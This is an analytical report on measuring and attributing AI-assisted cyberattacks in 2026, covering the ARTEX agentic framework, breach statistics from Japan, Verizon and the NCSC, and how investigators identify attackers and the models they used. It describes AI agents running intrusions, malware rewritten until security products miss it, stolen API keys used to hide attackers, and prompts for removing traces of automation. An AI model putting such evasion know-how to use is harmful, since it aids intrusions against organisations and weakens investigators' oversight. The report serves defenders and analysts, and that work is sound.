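According to Greig, companies that investigate break-ins told Reuters that they had seen between 30% and 100% more breaches over the previous month than in the previous year. This figure is more useful because the companies didn't have to recognise the use of AI, which is one of the main difficulties in counting AI attacks. But it also doesn't show how many of the breaches involved AI. A firm's caseload depends on its reputation and staff as well as on the number of attacks. The Reuters story was about overwhelmed firms turning victims away, so their caseloads may understate the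 rise in demand, although victims who approached several firms could also make demand look higher than it was.

### What 8,427 ARTEX consoles can show

ARTEX operators control the framework through a web page called a console, and many leave it visible to anyone online. The security firm Intezer searched internet scans from 1 June to 24 November 2026 and found 8,427 consoles. Of these, 7,596 first appeared after the developer withdrew the code on 8 October.

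The number of new consoles rose from fewer than 10 a week in August to between 900 and 1,300 a week after the withdrawal. This is strong evidence that the withdrawal failed to stop ARTEX from spreading, but it doesn't show that the withdrawal caused the spread. An English translation appeared on GitHub on the day of the withdrawal, and security companies were publicising attacks that used the framework. Both would have attracted criminals, researchers and curious programmers.

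Another count is much lower. Lake (2026), in *ARTEX*, reported on 5 November that Censys, a company that scans the internet, had detected 1,465 machines with exposed copies. The two numbers are less inconsistent than they look, because Intezer added up every console seen over almost six months, while Censys seems to have counted those online at about the same time. Half of Intezer's consoles stayed reachable for eight days or less. If about 160 new ones appeared each day and each lasted eight days, then the number online at any moment would be

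160 × 8 ≈ 1,300

This check is rough because it uses the median lifespan instead of the average. The average would give a higher result, since 1,458 consoles lasted at least 30 days. Intezer found about 4,200 consoles online at some point in the final week of its data.

Intezer counted internet addresses, so neither number is a count of attackers. An operator who moved to a new server would appear twice, and an attacker who kept the console hidden would not appear at all. Many consoles belonged to researchers or professional testers. TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* reports that at least a tenth of the exposed copies in the lower count, which would be roughly 150, were on machines with other malicious tools. But the same article describes those tools as "offensive security tooling", which legitimate testers use too.

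The number of consoles is an even weaker guide to the number of attacks, since a console might never be used in an attack or might be used against hundreds of organisations. The headline of Poireault (2026), *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns*, is therefore too strong if "activity" means attacks. The Censys count shows that far more people had installed ARTEX than the known campaigns would require, and some of the unexplained installations probably belong to unreported attackers.

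### Japan's 830 reports in 16 days

Japan has better figures than most countries because its privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, requires companies to report a leak of personal data within three to five days of discovering it. *Double Trouble* (Nippon.com, 2026) reports that the commission received 830 reports of unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, up from fewer than 200 a month from April to June. *Information on 260 M. People in Japan Compromised since April* (Jiji Press, 2026) gives the figures for July to September. Subtracting the reports from July onwards from the total of 2,094 leaves 514 for April to June.

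| Period | Reports | Days | Reports per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 to March 2026 | 1,256 | 365 | 3.4 |
| April to June 2026 | 514 | 91 | 5.6 |
| July | 212 | 31 | 6.8 |
| August | 235 | 31 | 7.6 |
| September | 303 | 30 | 10.1 |
| 1 to 16 October | 830 | 16 | 51.9 |

The daily rate in October was about nine times the spring rate and five times September's. Reports had been rising for months before the jump, and the spring rate was well above the previous year's average.

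Nippon.com writes that many of the breaches "are thought" to have involved AI, because AI tools are good at finding and exploiting weaknesses. That is a reason to suspect AI, but the commission's count does not record whether attackers used it. Several other things could have raised the number:

- **Shared suppliers:** One attack on a cloud service can produce reports from many of its customers.
- **Publicity:** By 12 October Japan's ruling party was speaking of "a state of emergency in cyber space", according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Japan steps up warnings as cyberattacks expose millions of records*. Warnings like this may prompt companies to check their systems and report what they find.
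- **Late discovery:** Companies report when they discover a breach, so some of October's reports may concern break-ins from the summer.
- **A change of target:** A few busy groups might have turned to Japan, or found a flaw in software that is popular there, with or without AI.
- **Early figures:** The commission had never published preliminary statistics before, and later checks may remove duplicates or reclassify some reports.

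A single attack on a supplier could greatly increase the number of breach reports. On 13 November an attack on KARTE, a service run by the Japanese company Plaid, led to breaches at about 2,200 companies, according to Jiji Press's *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026). If each company had filed a report, the attack would have produced more reports than the commission received from April to mid-October.

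The same article also gives a count by MM Research Institute, a private firm, which found 237 data breaches in November. Of these, 52 were at cloud service providers, up from fewer than 10 a month until the summer. The firm's total for the month is less than a third of the commission's for half a month, so the two probably count different things. But the rise in breaches at cloud providers supports the idea that a modest number of attacks led to many reports.

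Publicity and late discovery are less convincing as full explanations, because the largest leaks also became more frequent. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) reports that six incidents since April had each exposed more than 10 million people's data. Four were reported in October and two in the previous six months. Companies already had a duty to report, and a leak of that size would be hard to overlook. Unless one supplier was behind several of the four, serious breaches in Japan did increase. AI is a plausible cause, but the figures do not show how much of the increase it explains.

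The totals also leave out financial and telecommunications firms, so the true number of breaches was probably higher.

### Verizon's 31% and what it measures

The American telecommunications company Verizon publishes a yearly analysis of data breaches, using its own cases and information from investigators, police and industry. In the 2026 edition, 31% of breaches began with attackers exploiting a software flaw, up from 20% the year before, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon DBIR*. For the first time in the report's 19 years, more breaches began with software flaws than with stolen passwords.

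The 31% figure is the share of breaches that began with the exploitation of a flaw, whether or not AI helped find it. Some coverage presented it as a statistic about AI, including Hackread's *Verizon DBIR*, whose headline stated that AI had helped hackers exploit flaws in 31% of recent breaches. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) made this mistake easy by putting the figure in the same sentence as a statement that AI was accelerating attacks "from months to hours".

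A share can also rise without any increase in the thing it describes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that flaws led to 20 of 100 breaches one year. The next year they lead to 20 again, but better passwords reduce the other breaches from 80 to 45:

20 ÷ (20 + 45) ≈ 31%

Attackers exploited the same number of flaws as before. A similar effect may partly explain Verizon's result, since the share of breaches that began with stolen passwords fell.

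Verizon's researchers attribute the rise more to slow updating than to AI, according to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR*. Organisations completely fixed only 26% of critical flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before, the National Law Review reports. Slow updating explains the data well, but AI may also contribute, because the same delay is more dangerous if AI helps attackers exploit flaws sooner.

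Verizon's figures cover incidents from November 2024 to October 2025 (Help Net Security, *Verizon DBIR*, 2026). They end nine months before ARTEX appeared, so they can't show whether attacks surged in the autumn of 2026. Verizon thought AI was mainly helping attackers automate familiar techniques, but added that this assessment might already be obsolete, according to CGTN (2026).

Verizon also reported that attackers typically used AI for 15 techniques. That number probably comes from Anthropic, which gave Verizon some of the results of its study of 832 banned accounts. If so, it describes users whom one lab banned, not the attackers behind the breaches in Verizon's data.

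### Two British statements, three weeks apart

On 3 November 2026, British officials said that software makers were finding far more flaws than before, but that experts had not yet seen "a corresponding rise in exploitation" (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). On 24 November, the NCSC announced a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency seems to have either changed its mind or missed a surge that had already begun.

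The statements measure different things, though. The earlier one compares the exploitation of flaws with their discovery, which had grown enormously. The developers of Linux, the operating system that runs much of the internet, had fixed more than a thousand flaws in one month. Exploitation could have risen by a fifth without keeping pace with discovery. The later statement is about attacks that used AI, whatever weakness they exploited. Many of the weaknesses the NCSC listed were exposed passwords and configuration mistakes that no software update would fix. Judging by Faisal's account, the later statement covered automated attempts as well as successful break-ins.

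AI-assisted attacks could rise while the total stayed the same if criminals who used to work by hand switched to frameworks. Martin's reports give no figures for either statement, so outsiders can't check whether this happened.

There is still some tension between the two statements, because the rise reported in November supposedly began in September, when officials preparing the earlier statement might have been expected to notice it. They may have been working from older information. Investigators had also learned a good deal between the two statements about what to look for. Google published its guidance on ARTEX four days before the first statement, Microsoft published an analysis three days after it, and the FBI issued its alert on 13 November. Some of the rise that the NCSC saw may therefore be due to investigators recognising more cases.

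An invented example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose attackers break into 1,000 companies in September and another 1,000 in November, using AI in 400 cases each month, and every victim reports. In September investigators recognise AI in 80 of the 400 cases. By November they have read the alerts and recognise it in 160 of the 400.

| | September | November |
|---|---|---|
| Break-ins | 1,000 | 1,000 |
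| Break-ins using AI | 400 | 400 |
| Share recognised | 20% | 40% |
| Recorded AI attacks | 80 | 160 |

Recorded AI attacks can rise simply because investigators identify a larger share of them. If there were 400 AI attacks in each of two months, and investigators identified 20% in the first and 40% in the second, the recorded number would double from 80 to 160. Even if the real number fell to 300 in the second month, they would record 120, a rise of 50%. Recorded attacks could also fall while the real number grew, if attackers switched to frameworks that left fewer signs of AI use.

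The Japanese figures and the heavier caseloads at investigation firms don't depend on anyone identifying AI, so better recognition of AI can't explain them. Together with the NCSC's statement, they make it likely that attacks increased in the autumn and that AI contributed, but none of this evidence supports a particular percentage.

### How much harm AI adds

A reliable count of AI attacks would still be a poor guide to harm, because a few attacks do much of the damage. Of the 830 Japanese reports in October, 588 concerned leaks that affected fewer than 100,000 people each, and four concerned leaks that affected more than 10 million each. The 588 smaller leaks would have had to affect an average of about 68,000 people each to match the four largest, which affected at least 40 million in total.

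The most quoted measure of harm in Japan is the roughly 260 million people affected since April, about twice the country's population. This total counts many people more than once. Someone whose details leaked from both a restaurant chain and an airline is counted twice, and may have suffered nothing worse than unwanted email. The total also doesn't measure the cost to companies of investigating breaches, rebuilding systems or losing business while offline.

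Even with a complete bill for every attack, it would be wrong to charge the whole amount to AI. Suppose an extortion crew could have robbed 10 companies by hand but robs 15 with AI, and each loses $100,000. The AI-assisted attacks cost $1.5 million, but the harm that AI added is only

(15 − 10) × $100,000 = $500,000

These numbers are invented, and in practice the second figure is as hard to establish as uplift. The same difficulty affects fraud, where complaints that mentioned AI accounted for about 4% of the losses reported to the FBI in 2025.

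The added harm could also be larger than the attackers' own records suggest. A company might spend heavily on emergency repairs even if the attackers stole nothing. The European Commission took services offline to protect them.

### What better measurement would need

Investigators would first need a shared definition of an attack that uses AI. It could separate three kinds of use: AI that helped someone prepare, AI that wrote tools used in the attack, and AI agents that ran commands against the victim. Investigators could then count a translated ransom note separately from a break-in that an agent carried out without human supervision. They should also separate attempts from successful break-ins, and count an attack on a supplier once while recording how many customers it affected.

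In November 2026, CISA and the NCSC both used the term "agentic offensive framework", and CISA published a short definition. The definition covers frameworks that automate "stages" of an attack but sets no minimum number, so two investigators could still disagree about whether a borderline case qualifies.

Mandatory reports would need a field for AI use, but a yes-or-no question would make the figures less accurate, because many victims would tick "no" when they had found no evidence of AI or had never looked for it. The form should separate direct evidence, such as recovered logs, from suspicion based on the attack's speed, and include a "not examined" option. Analysts could then tell whether a rise in AI cases came from more attacks or from more examinations.

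A field for AI use is of little use if the evidence has been lost by the time someone fills it in. CISA's alert advises organisations to store their logs on a separate, protected system and to practise preserving files and memory after an attack. The advice is meant to help defenders, but the same records would let investigators re-examine the spring's cases using what they had learned by the autumn. If they found far more AI use than they had at the time, they would know that part of the apparent rise came from better recognition.

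The third requirement is a fixed sample of organisations that the same investigators examine in the same way every year. It would need to be large. Suppose 5% of organisations suffer a break-in each year and 40% of break-ins involve AI. A sample of 500 organisations would produce about 25 break-ins, and the margin of error on the 40% would be

1.96 × √(0.40 × 0.60 / 25) ≈ 0.19

or 19 percentage points either way, too wide to detect anything but a huge change. With 10,000 organisations and 500 break-ins, the margin would shrink to about 4 points. These rates are invented too, but they show why a single security firm with a few dozen AI cases can't measure a national trend.

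Governments took some steps in 2026 that could improve the data on attacks. Japan's commission began to publish preliminary figures within weeks, which made October's jump visible while it was still happening. Zurier reports that the FBI's Countershift campaign aims to "streamline reporting" so that suspected intrusions reach investigators sooner. Easier reporting should eventually produce a fuller count, but in the first year it will also make attacks appear to rise.

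Britain may have the best chance of building a fixed sample. The NCSC plans to spend £60 million on the first phase of Cyber Shield, a network of AI agents that will detect and block attacks inside organisations across the country. If the same organisations stayed in the network and the agents recorded attacks consistently, the agency could compare one year with the next. But Cyber Shield is meant for defence, and upgrades to the agents would change what they detect. The NCSC would need to keep running some of the older detection methods alongside the new ones to know whether the attacks had changed or only its ability to detect them.

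## Who was behind an operation

Even if defensive software recorded every break-in at the furniture chain, the police would still have to find the people responsible. Attribution used to mean establishing who carried out an attack and for whom. It now also means establishing whether the attackers used AI and, if so, which model.

An investigator may be able to answer one of these questions well and the others hardly at all. For example, the police might trace the chain's stolen database to two people in a rented flat without learning whether a rival retailer had paid them to take it or they were still looking for a buyer. The two might also have run one company's coding agent with another company's model, on the account of a dentist who knew nothing about it.

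Investigators have traditionally looked at attackers' servers and internet addresses, tools, language, choice of targets, working hours and skill. AI makes most of these clues less informative to someone who can see only the victim's network. But it also creates detailed records of the attackers' requests, which can reveal a lot to anyone who obtains them.

### Which people carried out the attack

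The attacks on South Korean banks in the autumn of 2026, which affected at least five lenders, show that an attacker can reveal a lot without being identified. CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026) did not name the attacker, although the firm had found a great deal of the attacker's material. This material included ARTEX settings, Claude Code session histories, and "memory files", in which an agent keeps notes from one session to the next, according to Bot Mutiny's *ARTEX AI and Claude Code Linked to South Korea Bank Hacks* (2026).

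In one session the attacker asked for help with a security researcher's CV that described the results of the hacking. The Straits Times' *Suspect behind South Korea bank hacks may be 26-year-old in China* (2026) reports that the request gave an age of 26 and a location in China's Guangdong province. CrowdStrike thought these details probably belonged to the attacker but could not definitively identify anyone. The attacker whom OALABS studied had made a similar mistake by giving Claude a CV with his full name on it.

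The personal details in the bank attacker's request may be false. *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026) reports that the attacker first gave a September 2007 birth date, which would make them 19. The request also included a Telegram username that CrowdStrike had seen in other activity, including a suspected attack on a Chinese payment platform. This suggests that one person was behind several operations, but a username can link someone's activities for years without revealing who they are.

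Internet addresses were less useful. South Korean police found 28 addresses connected to the attacks, most of which hid the attacker's real traces. The police told reporters that an address cannot establish where someone is, because traffic can pass through other places. They had also not ruled out that an organised group was behind the attacks.

AI could weaken this kind of evidence further by making servers easier to replace. GTG-20006, the Russian espionage group in Anthropic's report, used AI agents to research and register domain names, then set up the servers for its phishing emails. Attackers who can do this in minutes have less reason to reuse a server, so investigators get fewer chances to link one attack to another. However, an automated process may set up every server the same way, which would give investigators a new pattern to look for.

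The language of a message to a victim is now a poor clue to who sent it, because a model can write a fluent ransom note in Korean for someone who doesn't speak it. The language of the attacker's prompts is a better clue. CrowdStrike had "moderate confidence" that the bank attacker spoke Chinese, partly because the attacker's instructions were in Chinese. An attacker might write a few prompts in a foreign language to mislead investigators, but doing so for whole sessions would take a lot of effort when investigators might never see them.

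CrowdStrike also cited the attacker's use of ARTEX, which a Chinese developer made. That was a better clue then than it would be now, because an English translation appeared on 8 October, after the attacks.

Notes in a program's code are harder to interpret than prompts, because they show the language of whoever wrote the program, who may not be the person using it. Google's attribution of exploit_agent to Russian speakers rests on such notes, and Otto writes that its researchers did not name a group or a state. One note was an instruction to users on where to enter their API keys. It reads like ordinary help for a colleague or customer, so it probably wasn't planted to mislead investigators, but a customer might speak any language.

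Working hours used to give a rough idea of an attacker's time zone. Anthropic's Jacob Klein had cited the nine-to-six schedule of GTG-1002's operators as evidence of a link to China. Microsoft now points out that agents can work through nights, weekends and holidays (Greig, 2026, *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents*). People still have to sleep, so when they type new instructions remains informative. The lab that runs the model can see those times, but the victim usually can't.

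If Anthropic is right, the skill shown in an operation is no longer a reliable clue to who was behind it either. Mistakes may be more informative, because someone using a model can still leave files on a public server.

### Two Chinese groups and one public tool

Custom malware used to be one of the best clues to an attacker's identity because few people had a copy. Microsoft and CrowdStrike each linked ARTEX to a Chinese group in October 2026, but thousands of other people had installed it by then or soon afterwards, so finding it in an attack is weaker evidence of who was responsible.

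Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) attributed the ConnectWise attack to Storm-0940, a group active since 2021 that usually steals data. Greig reports that Microsoft based this on a match between internet addresses ConnectWise had published and addresses from Microsoft's own investigations of the group. The match is good evidence that the same attackers were involved in both sets of attacks, provided that nobody else was using the addresses at the time. The attribution to Storm-0940 also depends on Microsoft having identified the group correctly in the earlier cases.

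CrowdStrike had tracked the other group, Vapor Panda, since February 2021. The Hacker News' *Chinese Hackers Use AI-Powered ARTEX to Target Over 200 Organizations Worldwide* (2026) reports that Vapor Panda overlaps with a group that another security firm, Trend Micro, calls Earth Estries. Vapor Panda installed BLOODALCHEMY, malware derived from an older program called ShadowPad, at nine organisations. The group's targets included foreign ministries on several continents, a European country's presidency and intelligence bodies, and American defence and semiconductor organisations. CrowdStrike saw the campaign as an expansion of the group's established work.

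Kapko (2026) reports in *China-backed threat group used agentic AI pentesting tool* that the two campaigns were separate. An investigator who took the use of ARTEX as proof of a single attacker would have wrongly attributed both campaigns and the attack on the South Korean banks to the same culprit. Otto also reports that Google saw attackers use two other public frameworks, Cairn and PentAGI, against an American aerospace organisation and targets across Asia.

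A short calculation shows how much a clue loses when a tool becomes public. The odds that a suspect carried out an attack change as follows:

odds after = odds before × *P*(clue if the suspect did it) ÷ *P*(clue if someone else did)

Suppose investigators think there is a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that a certain group attacked a ministry. The group uses a private tool in 80% of its attacks, and the tool appears in only 1% of attacks by others. Finding it at the ministry gives

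(1 ÷ 4) × (0.80 ÷ 0.01) = 20

which is odds of 20 to 1, or about 95%. If the tool is public and appears in 40% of attacks by others, the result is

(1 ÷ 4) × (0.80 ÷ 0.40) = 0.5

or about 33%. The figures are invented, but they show why BLOODALCHEMY tells investigators more about Vapor Panda than ARTEX does.

AI can also make private malware weaker evidence of who was behind an attack. GTG-20006's AI agents kept changing its malware until security products no longer recognised it. Investigators often link attacks by finding the same code in them, so a group that rewrites its code for every operation is harder to track.

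A state service might also prefer a public tool because using one makes the service look like the tool's other users. Vapor Panda gave up some of that advantage by installing its own malware.

### Espionage with and without a known client

Who ordered an attack is the hardest question to answer from technical evidence, and the labels that companies and journalists use can hide this difficulty. CrowdStrike called Vapor Panda "China-based", which describes its location. The Hacker News called it "state-sponsored", which implies that a government pays for or directs the work. Adam Meyers, a senior vice president at CrowdStrike, told Kapko that the group was a "nation-state threat actor" that tended to choose targets Beijing considers economically or politically important.

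A group that serves the Chinese government's interests is state-aligned, but that doesn't show that the government ordered its operations. China's foreign ministry denied knowing about the ARTEX incidents, but it would probably have done so whether or not the government had ordered them.

The Changsha group, which Anthropic labelled GTG-10007, is the best example of how hard this distinction can be to draw. Two of its Chinese-speaking operators were undergraduates in computer and communication engineering. One had interned at Sangfor, a Chinese security company, and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another, QiAnXin.

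The group targeted about fifty organisations in fields including education, retail, energy, healthcare, finance and government. It ran several projects in parallel. In one, it searched for flaws in a major security product and found several that were previously unknown, which the operators confirmed in their own test laboratory. The same research also produced working exploits for several kinds of network and security equipment. In a separate project, the group tried to break into these kinds of equipment at government organisations around the world.

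Several facts suggest a government client. The group surveyed official networks in the Middle East, Europe and Southeast Asia. Its agents collected military doctrine, defence reporting and policy documents, then scored and summarised them in the style of intelligence reports. They delivered the summaries to a distribution portal, which suggests the operators expected someone to read them.

Other facts fit less well. Anthropic writes that the operators carried out hands-on intrusions only against victims in China. The group took students' personal data from an education company and got into a retailer's live systems, neither of which has an obvious connection to foreign intelligence. It also took citizens' names, phone numbers and home addresses from a Southeast Asian government agency. If the hands-on work was all in China, AI agents must have done most of that intrusion by themselves.

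Anthropic calls the Changsha group's operation espionage and describes the collected material as "aligned with state intelligence priorities", but reports no orders, payments or contact with an agency. The operators could have been working for the state, building something to sell to it, or trying to impress a future employer. Someone who finds a zero-day can look for a buyer afterwards. In the same report, Anthropic states that it found no evidence of government direction behind a French advertising firm's influence campaign. It makes no such statement about the Changsha group, so it remains unclear whether the state directed the operation.

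Anthropic is more definite about GTG-20006, which it links to Russian state espionage. One operator spoke Russian and used the handle "JackPoterz", and Anthropic judged the group's methods and targets typical of Russian state-linked spying. It also found its attribution consistent with public reporting that ties the actor to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for a group that the American and British governments link to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

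The targets are the most persuasive part of this case. GTG-20006 targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. It copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and spent several days working out how a stolen drone vision system was built. It also exported Russian- and Ukrainian-language WhatsApp conversations and targeted at least two former senior Ukrainian officials. When it intercepted hotel guests' internet traffic, it was particularly interested in people connected with Ukraine. The collection as a whole would be much more useful to a government at war with Ukraine than to a criminal, though a criminal might steal drone designs to sell.

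Even so, "consistent with" is a cautious phrase. The same evidence could fit a private contractor working for a Russian agency, and Anthropic again published no evidence of orders or payments. Its conclusion also isn't wholly independent, because it refers to earlier public reporting. The evidence for state direction is still much stronger than in the Changsha case, because the targets form a coherent pattern and other investigators had already linked the actor to a known state group.

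### Stolen keys and false resellers

Suppose the two extortionists steal the API key for the furniture chain's customer-service chatbot, then use it to access the lab's model for an attack on a shoe shop. The lab's records would list their requests under the furniture chain's account, and the lab would bill the chain for them.

Anthropic says criminals can sell stolen access, use it to run attacks at someone else's expense, and hide behind its real owner. An attacker in the ShinyHunters cases used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. The French-speaking hacktivist's software switched among stolen keys so that its requests mixed with those of the keys' legitimate owners.

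This makes the name on an account weak evidence of who was using it. A lab that examines the requests may still notice a change in use, even if the customer doesn't, because a furniture shop's chatbot, for example, has no reason to ask about another company's network.

Attackers may also reach a model through a reseller, which passes many people's requests to the model through its own accounts. The model's provider may then see only the reseller. According to Bot Mutiny, CrowdStrike thought the attacker in South Korea had probably reached DeepSeek this way.

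Some resellers defraud their customers. GTG-50021, a group of Russian and Ukrainian speakers, advertised cheap access to Claude but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model. Its software also stole the customers' Anthropic logins, which the group sold to other resellers for malicious use. An account used in an attack could therefore belong to a customer who had no part in it. A criminal who bought the service could also mistakenly tell the police that Claude had helped.

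The name of a coding agent can mislead in the same way. The South Korean attacker used Claude Code for some sessions, but Lee reports that these ran on GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, and on Grok 4.6. Headlines about "Claude agents" named the software correctly, but readers could easily think they referred to the model. Anthropic would have had no record of requests sent to another company's model.

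Even recovered transcripts may not identify every model a group used. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) names DeepSeek as one of the two models the group used but describes the other only as a commercial language model.

### Signs that an attacker used AI

Without prompts or recovered files, investigators must infer AI use from what happened on the victim's network. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) lists fast decisions, rapid changes to failed requests and the use of newly discovered passwords as common signs of an AI agent. Analysts also look for a framework's name and traces in code.

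| Sign | Why it suggests AI | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| High speed | People read and type slowly | Ordinary scripts are fast too, and an operator can slow an agent down |
| Rapid correction of failed requests | A model can read an error and try something else | A programmer can prepare alternatives in advance |
| Immediate use of new passwords | An agent can test each password on other systems as it works | Older tools can also do this automatically |
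| A framework's name in files or web requests | Some tools label their own activity | Attackers can remove the label or copy it |
| Long notes, textbook layout or invented facts in code | Models often write this way | A person may have copied the code, and attackers can tidy it |

Speed is the easiest sign of automation to measure. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike told Kapko that attackers working by hand typically issued up to 40 commands an hour, whereas ARTEX could exceed 1,500. No person could read each result and choose the next command every 2.4 seconds, so software must have been issuing the commands. The speed alone doesn't show that the software was a language model.

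In the ConnectWise attack, Microsoft counted as many as 2,900 sign-in attempts a minute, but simple password-guessing programs can also work at that pace. Greig reports that nearly 98% of the activity Microsoft recorded was responses from locked accounts. Continuing to try locked accounts looks more like a fixed script than an agent learning from its errors. The sign-in attempts are therefore poor evidence of AI, although an agent may well have started the script.

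Corrections are more informative when they respond to a specific problem. If a request fails because a form has an unusual extra field, and the next request fills in that field correctly two seconds later, the correction probably didn't come from a prepared list of alternatives. A skilled person could make the same correction, but not that quickly or hundreds of times in an hour.

The text a program uses to identify itself to a website is a convenient clue, but it is easy to change. The FBI warns that attackers may alter it after they finish their first survey. They may also add words such as "authorized" to make an attack look like a legitimate security test. Someone who wanted to blame ARTEX users for an attack could add the framework's name just as easily.

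Traces in code have a different weakness, because they concern how someone wrote a program, not how they used it. The Google Threat Intelligence Group relied partly on such traces when it concluded that AI had helped criminals develop a zero-day exploit. Plenty of legitimate programmers now use AI, so an attacker who copies public code may copy traces of AI with it. A malware author could also ask a model to remove the traces, as operators in Anthropic's influence cases asked Claude to remove the marks of automated writing from their texts.

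These uncertainties also affect counts of attacks by agents. CrowdStrike told Kapko that it had seen roughly 45 in September and 126 in October, before the month was over. Better recognition of such attacks may explain part of the increase, but probably not all of it.

### What agents record about their operators

AI can also make attackers easier to investigate. Attackers have to give an agent instructions, and a framework works better if it stores its targets, passwords and progress. If an attacker leaves files with this information on an open server, investigators get a record that a person typing commands from memory would never have created.

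The Vapor Panda transcripts help to separate what the AI agents discovered from what their operator already had. They show the operator directing agents to extract administrators' passwords and check which machines had security software. The operator also gave an agent a set of keys that the victim had not changed since 2022. The victim's network logs might show someone using those keys, but not that a person had supplied them to the agent.

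Attack tools that are easy to detect also help investigators. Google found that systems like exploit_agent give up stealth for speed and leave conspicuous traces, according to Otto. A defender who notices these traces can preserve evidence before the attackers remove it. Attackers who run dozens of agents also have more files and servers to hide, and one mistake may expose the whole operation.

An AI lab can see an operation from the attacker's side while it is still under way. Anthropic knew about the Changsha student's internship and job interview, which would have been almost impossible to learn from a victim's server. It could also see that work continued while the operators were away.

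Security firms usually grade their conclusions as low, moderate or high confidence. The published cases would justify roughly these grades for each kind of evidence taken alone:

| Evidence | Which people acted | For whom they acted | Whether and which AI they used |
|---|---|---|---|
| An internet address | Low | Low | None |
| A public framework such as ARTEX | Low | Low | High that they used an agent, if files or logs confirm the framework; low for the model |
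| Matching private malware and servers across several attacks | Moderate to high for the group, low for named individuals | Low to moderate | Low |
| A long, consistent pattern of targets | Low | Moderate | None |
| Speed or style of code | Low | None | Low, or moderate alongside specific corrections |
| Recovered prompts and settings | Moderate, or high if personal details have independent support | Low, unless they mention a client | High |
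| A lab's account records | Moderate, but low if the key may be stolen | Low to moderate | High for that lab's own models |

Clues can support each other only if they come from different sources. One person who wanted to look Chinese might both write prompts in Chinese and use a Chinese framework. It would be much harder to fake a combination of matching malware, addresses that a second company recorded and five years of similar targets.

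The middle column has no "high" entries because technical evidence rarely includes an order or a payment. A government may know about one from an informant or an intercepted call, but it often can't publish the proof without revealing its source. Outsiders then have to decide how far to trust the government, much as they do with a lab that keeps its logs private.

Confidence grades can also disappear when people repeat a finding. CrowdStrike told Kapko that it had confirmed break-ins, or had moderate confidence in them, at about 70% of Vapor Panda's more than 200 targets. The headline reported 140 compromised targets. The Hacker News instead counted the nine organisations where the group planted malware. That count covers only the deepest confirmed intrusions, so it understates how many targets the group compromised. The 140 may be too high because it includes cases that CrowdStrike had not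 confirmed.

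## What official assessments predict and how earlier forecasts fared

Government agencies also attach confidence grades to their forecasts, which makes it possible to check them later. Britain's NCSC has published three assessments of AI and cyberattacks since January 2024. The period covered by the first has ended and the second has about a year left, so there is now some evidence of their accuracy. So far, the NCSC has predicted how AI would affect phishing more accurately than who would be able to use it for hacking.

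### How the NCSC makes an assessment

NCSC analysts use classified and public sources to judge how likely each development is. Pat McFadden, the minister who presented the second assessment in May 2025, said the government was "declassifying an intelligence assessment", according to Tech Monitor. The government released the conclusions but not the intelligence behind them, so outsiders can check the forecasts only by comparing them with what later happens.

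The analysts choose their terms for likelihood from a fixed scale called the PHIA probability yardstick. It is named after the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, who sets standards for this work across the British government.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | Up to about 5% |
| Highly unlikely | About 10–20% |
| Unlikely | About 25–35% |
| Realistic possibility | About 40% to just under 50% |
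| Likely or probable | About 55–75% |
| Highly likely | About 80–90% |
| Almost certain | About 95% or more |

One failed forecast proves little on this scale. Suppose the NCSC calls ten unrelated developments "highly likely", and each really has an 85% chance of happening. The chance that all ten happen is only

0.85¹⁰ ≈ 20%

An agency that was always right about such things would probably be choosing its words too cautiously.

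A forecast also needs a time limit and may depend on assumptions. In January 2024 the NCSC assumed there would be no major breakthrough in "transformative AI", meaning AI that transforms society, and advised keeping that assumption under review.

### The three assessments compared

The second assessment was the NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*. The third, its *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026), covers the period to 2028. The agency also made judgements about that period in its annual review of 3 November 2026, which Constantin (2026) summarises in *NCSC annual review*. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, a think-tank's account of remarks by the NCSC's chief executive, gives another judgement about the period. The right-hand column below draws on Constantin's summary, the RUSI account and the review's chapter on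 AI.

| | January 2024, to 2025 | May 2025, to 2027 | Late 2026, to 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks overall | More attacks, with greater impact: almost certain | More frequent and more intense attacks: almost certain | Faster, larger and more efficient attacks: highly likely |
| Known flaws | Defenders will have less time to install updates: highly likely | Attackers will get better at exploiting known flaws: almost certain | Attackers will exploit known flaws in old technology at scale: likely |
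| States | The most capable are best placed to use AI in advanced operations: almost certain | Only the most capable will use AI's full potential: no grade | China, Russia and others will use AI routinely: highly likely |
| Criminals | Better access through AI will contribute to ransomware: likely | Criminals will use AI more: highly likely | Attackers will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure: highly likely |

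The first two rows changed little in almost three years, and the bottom row changed most. In 2024 the NCSC predicted that AI would contribute to ransomware, but nobody could measure that contribution. In 2025 it predicted that criminals would use AI more, which hardly anyone doubted. The latest forecast is about a specific kind of attack on critical infrastructure, such as power and water services. It is more useful than the other two because events could show it to be wrong.

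### Four judgements about criminals

| Judgement | Grade | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2024: less-skilled attackers will gain significantly in work such as spear phishing | Almost certain | Borne out |
| 2024: gains in malware, exploits and movement inside networks will go only to attackers who are already capable | Highly likely | Probably not borne out |
| 2024: AI will contribute to the ransomware threat | Likely | Not checkable |
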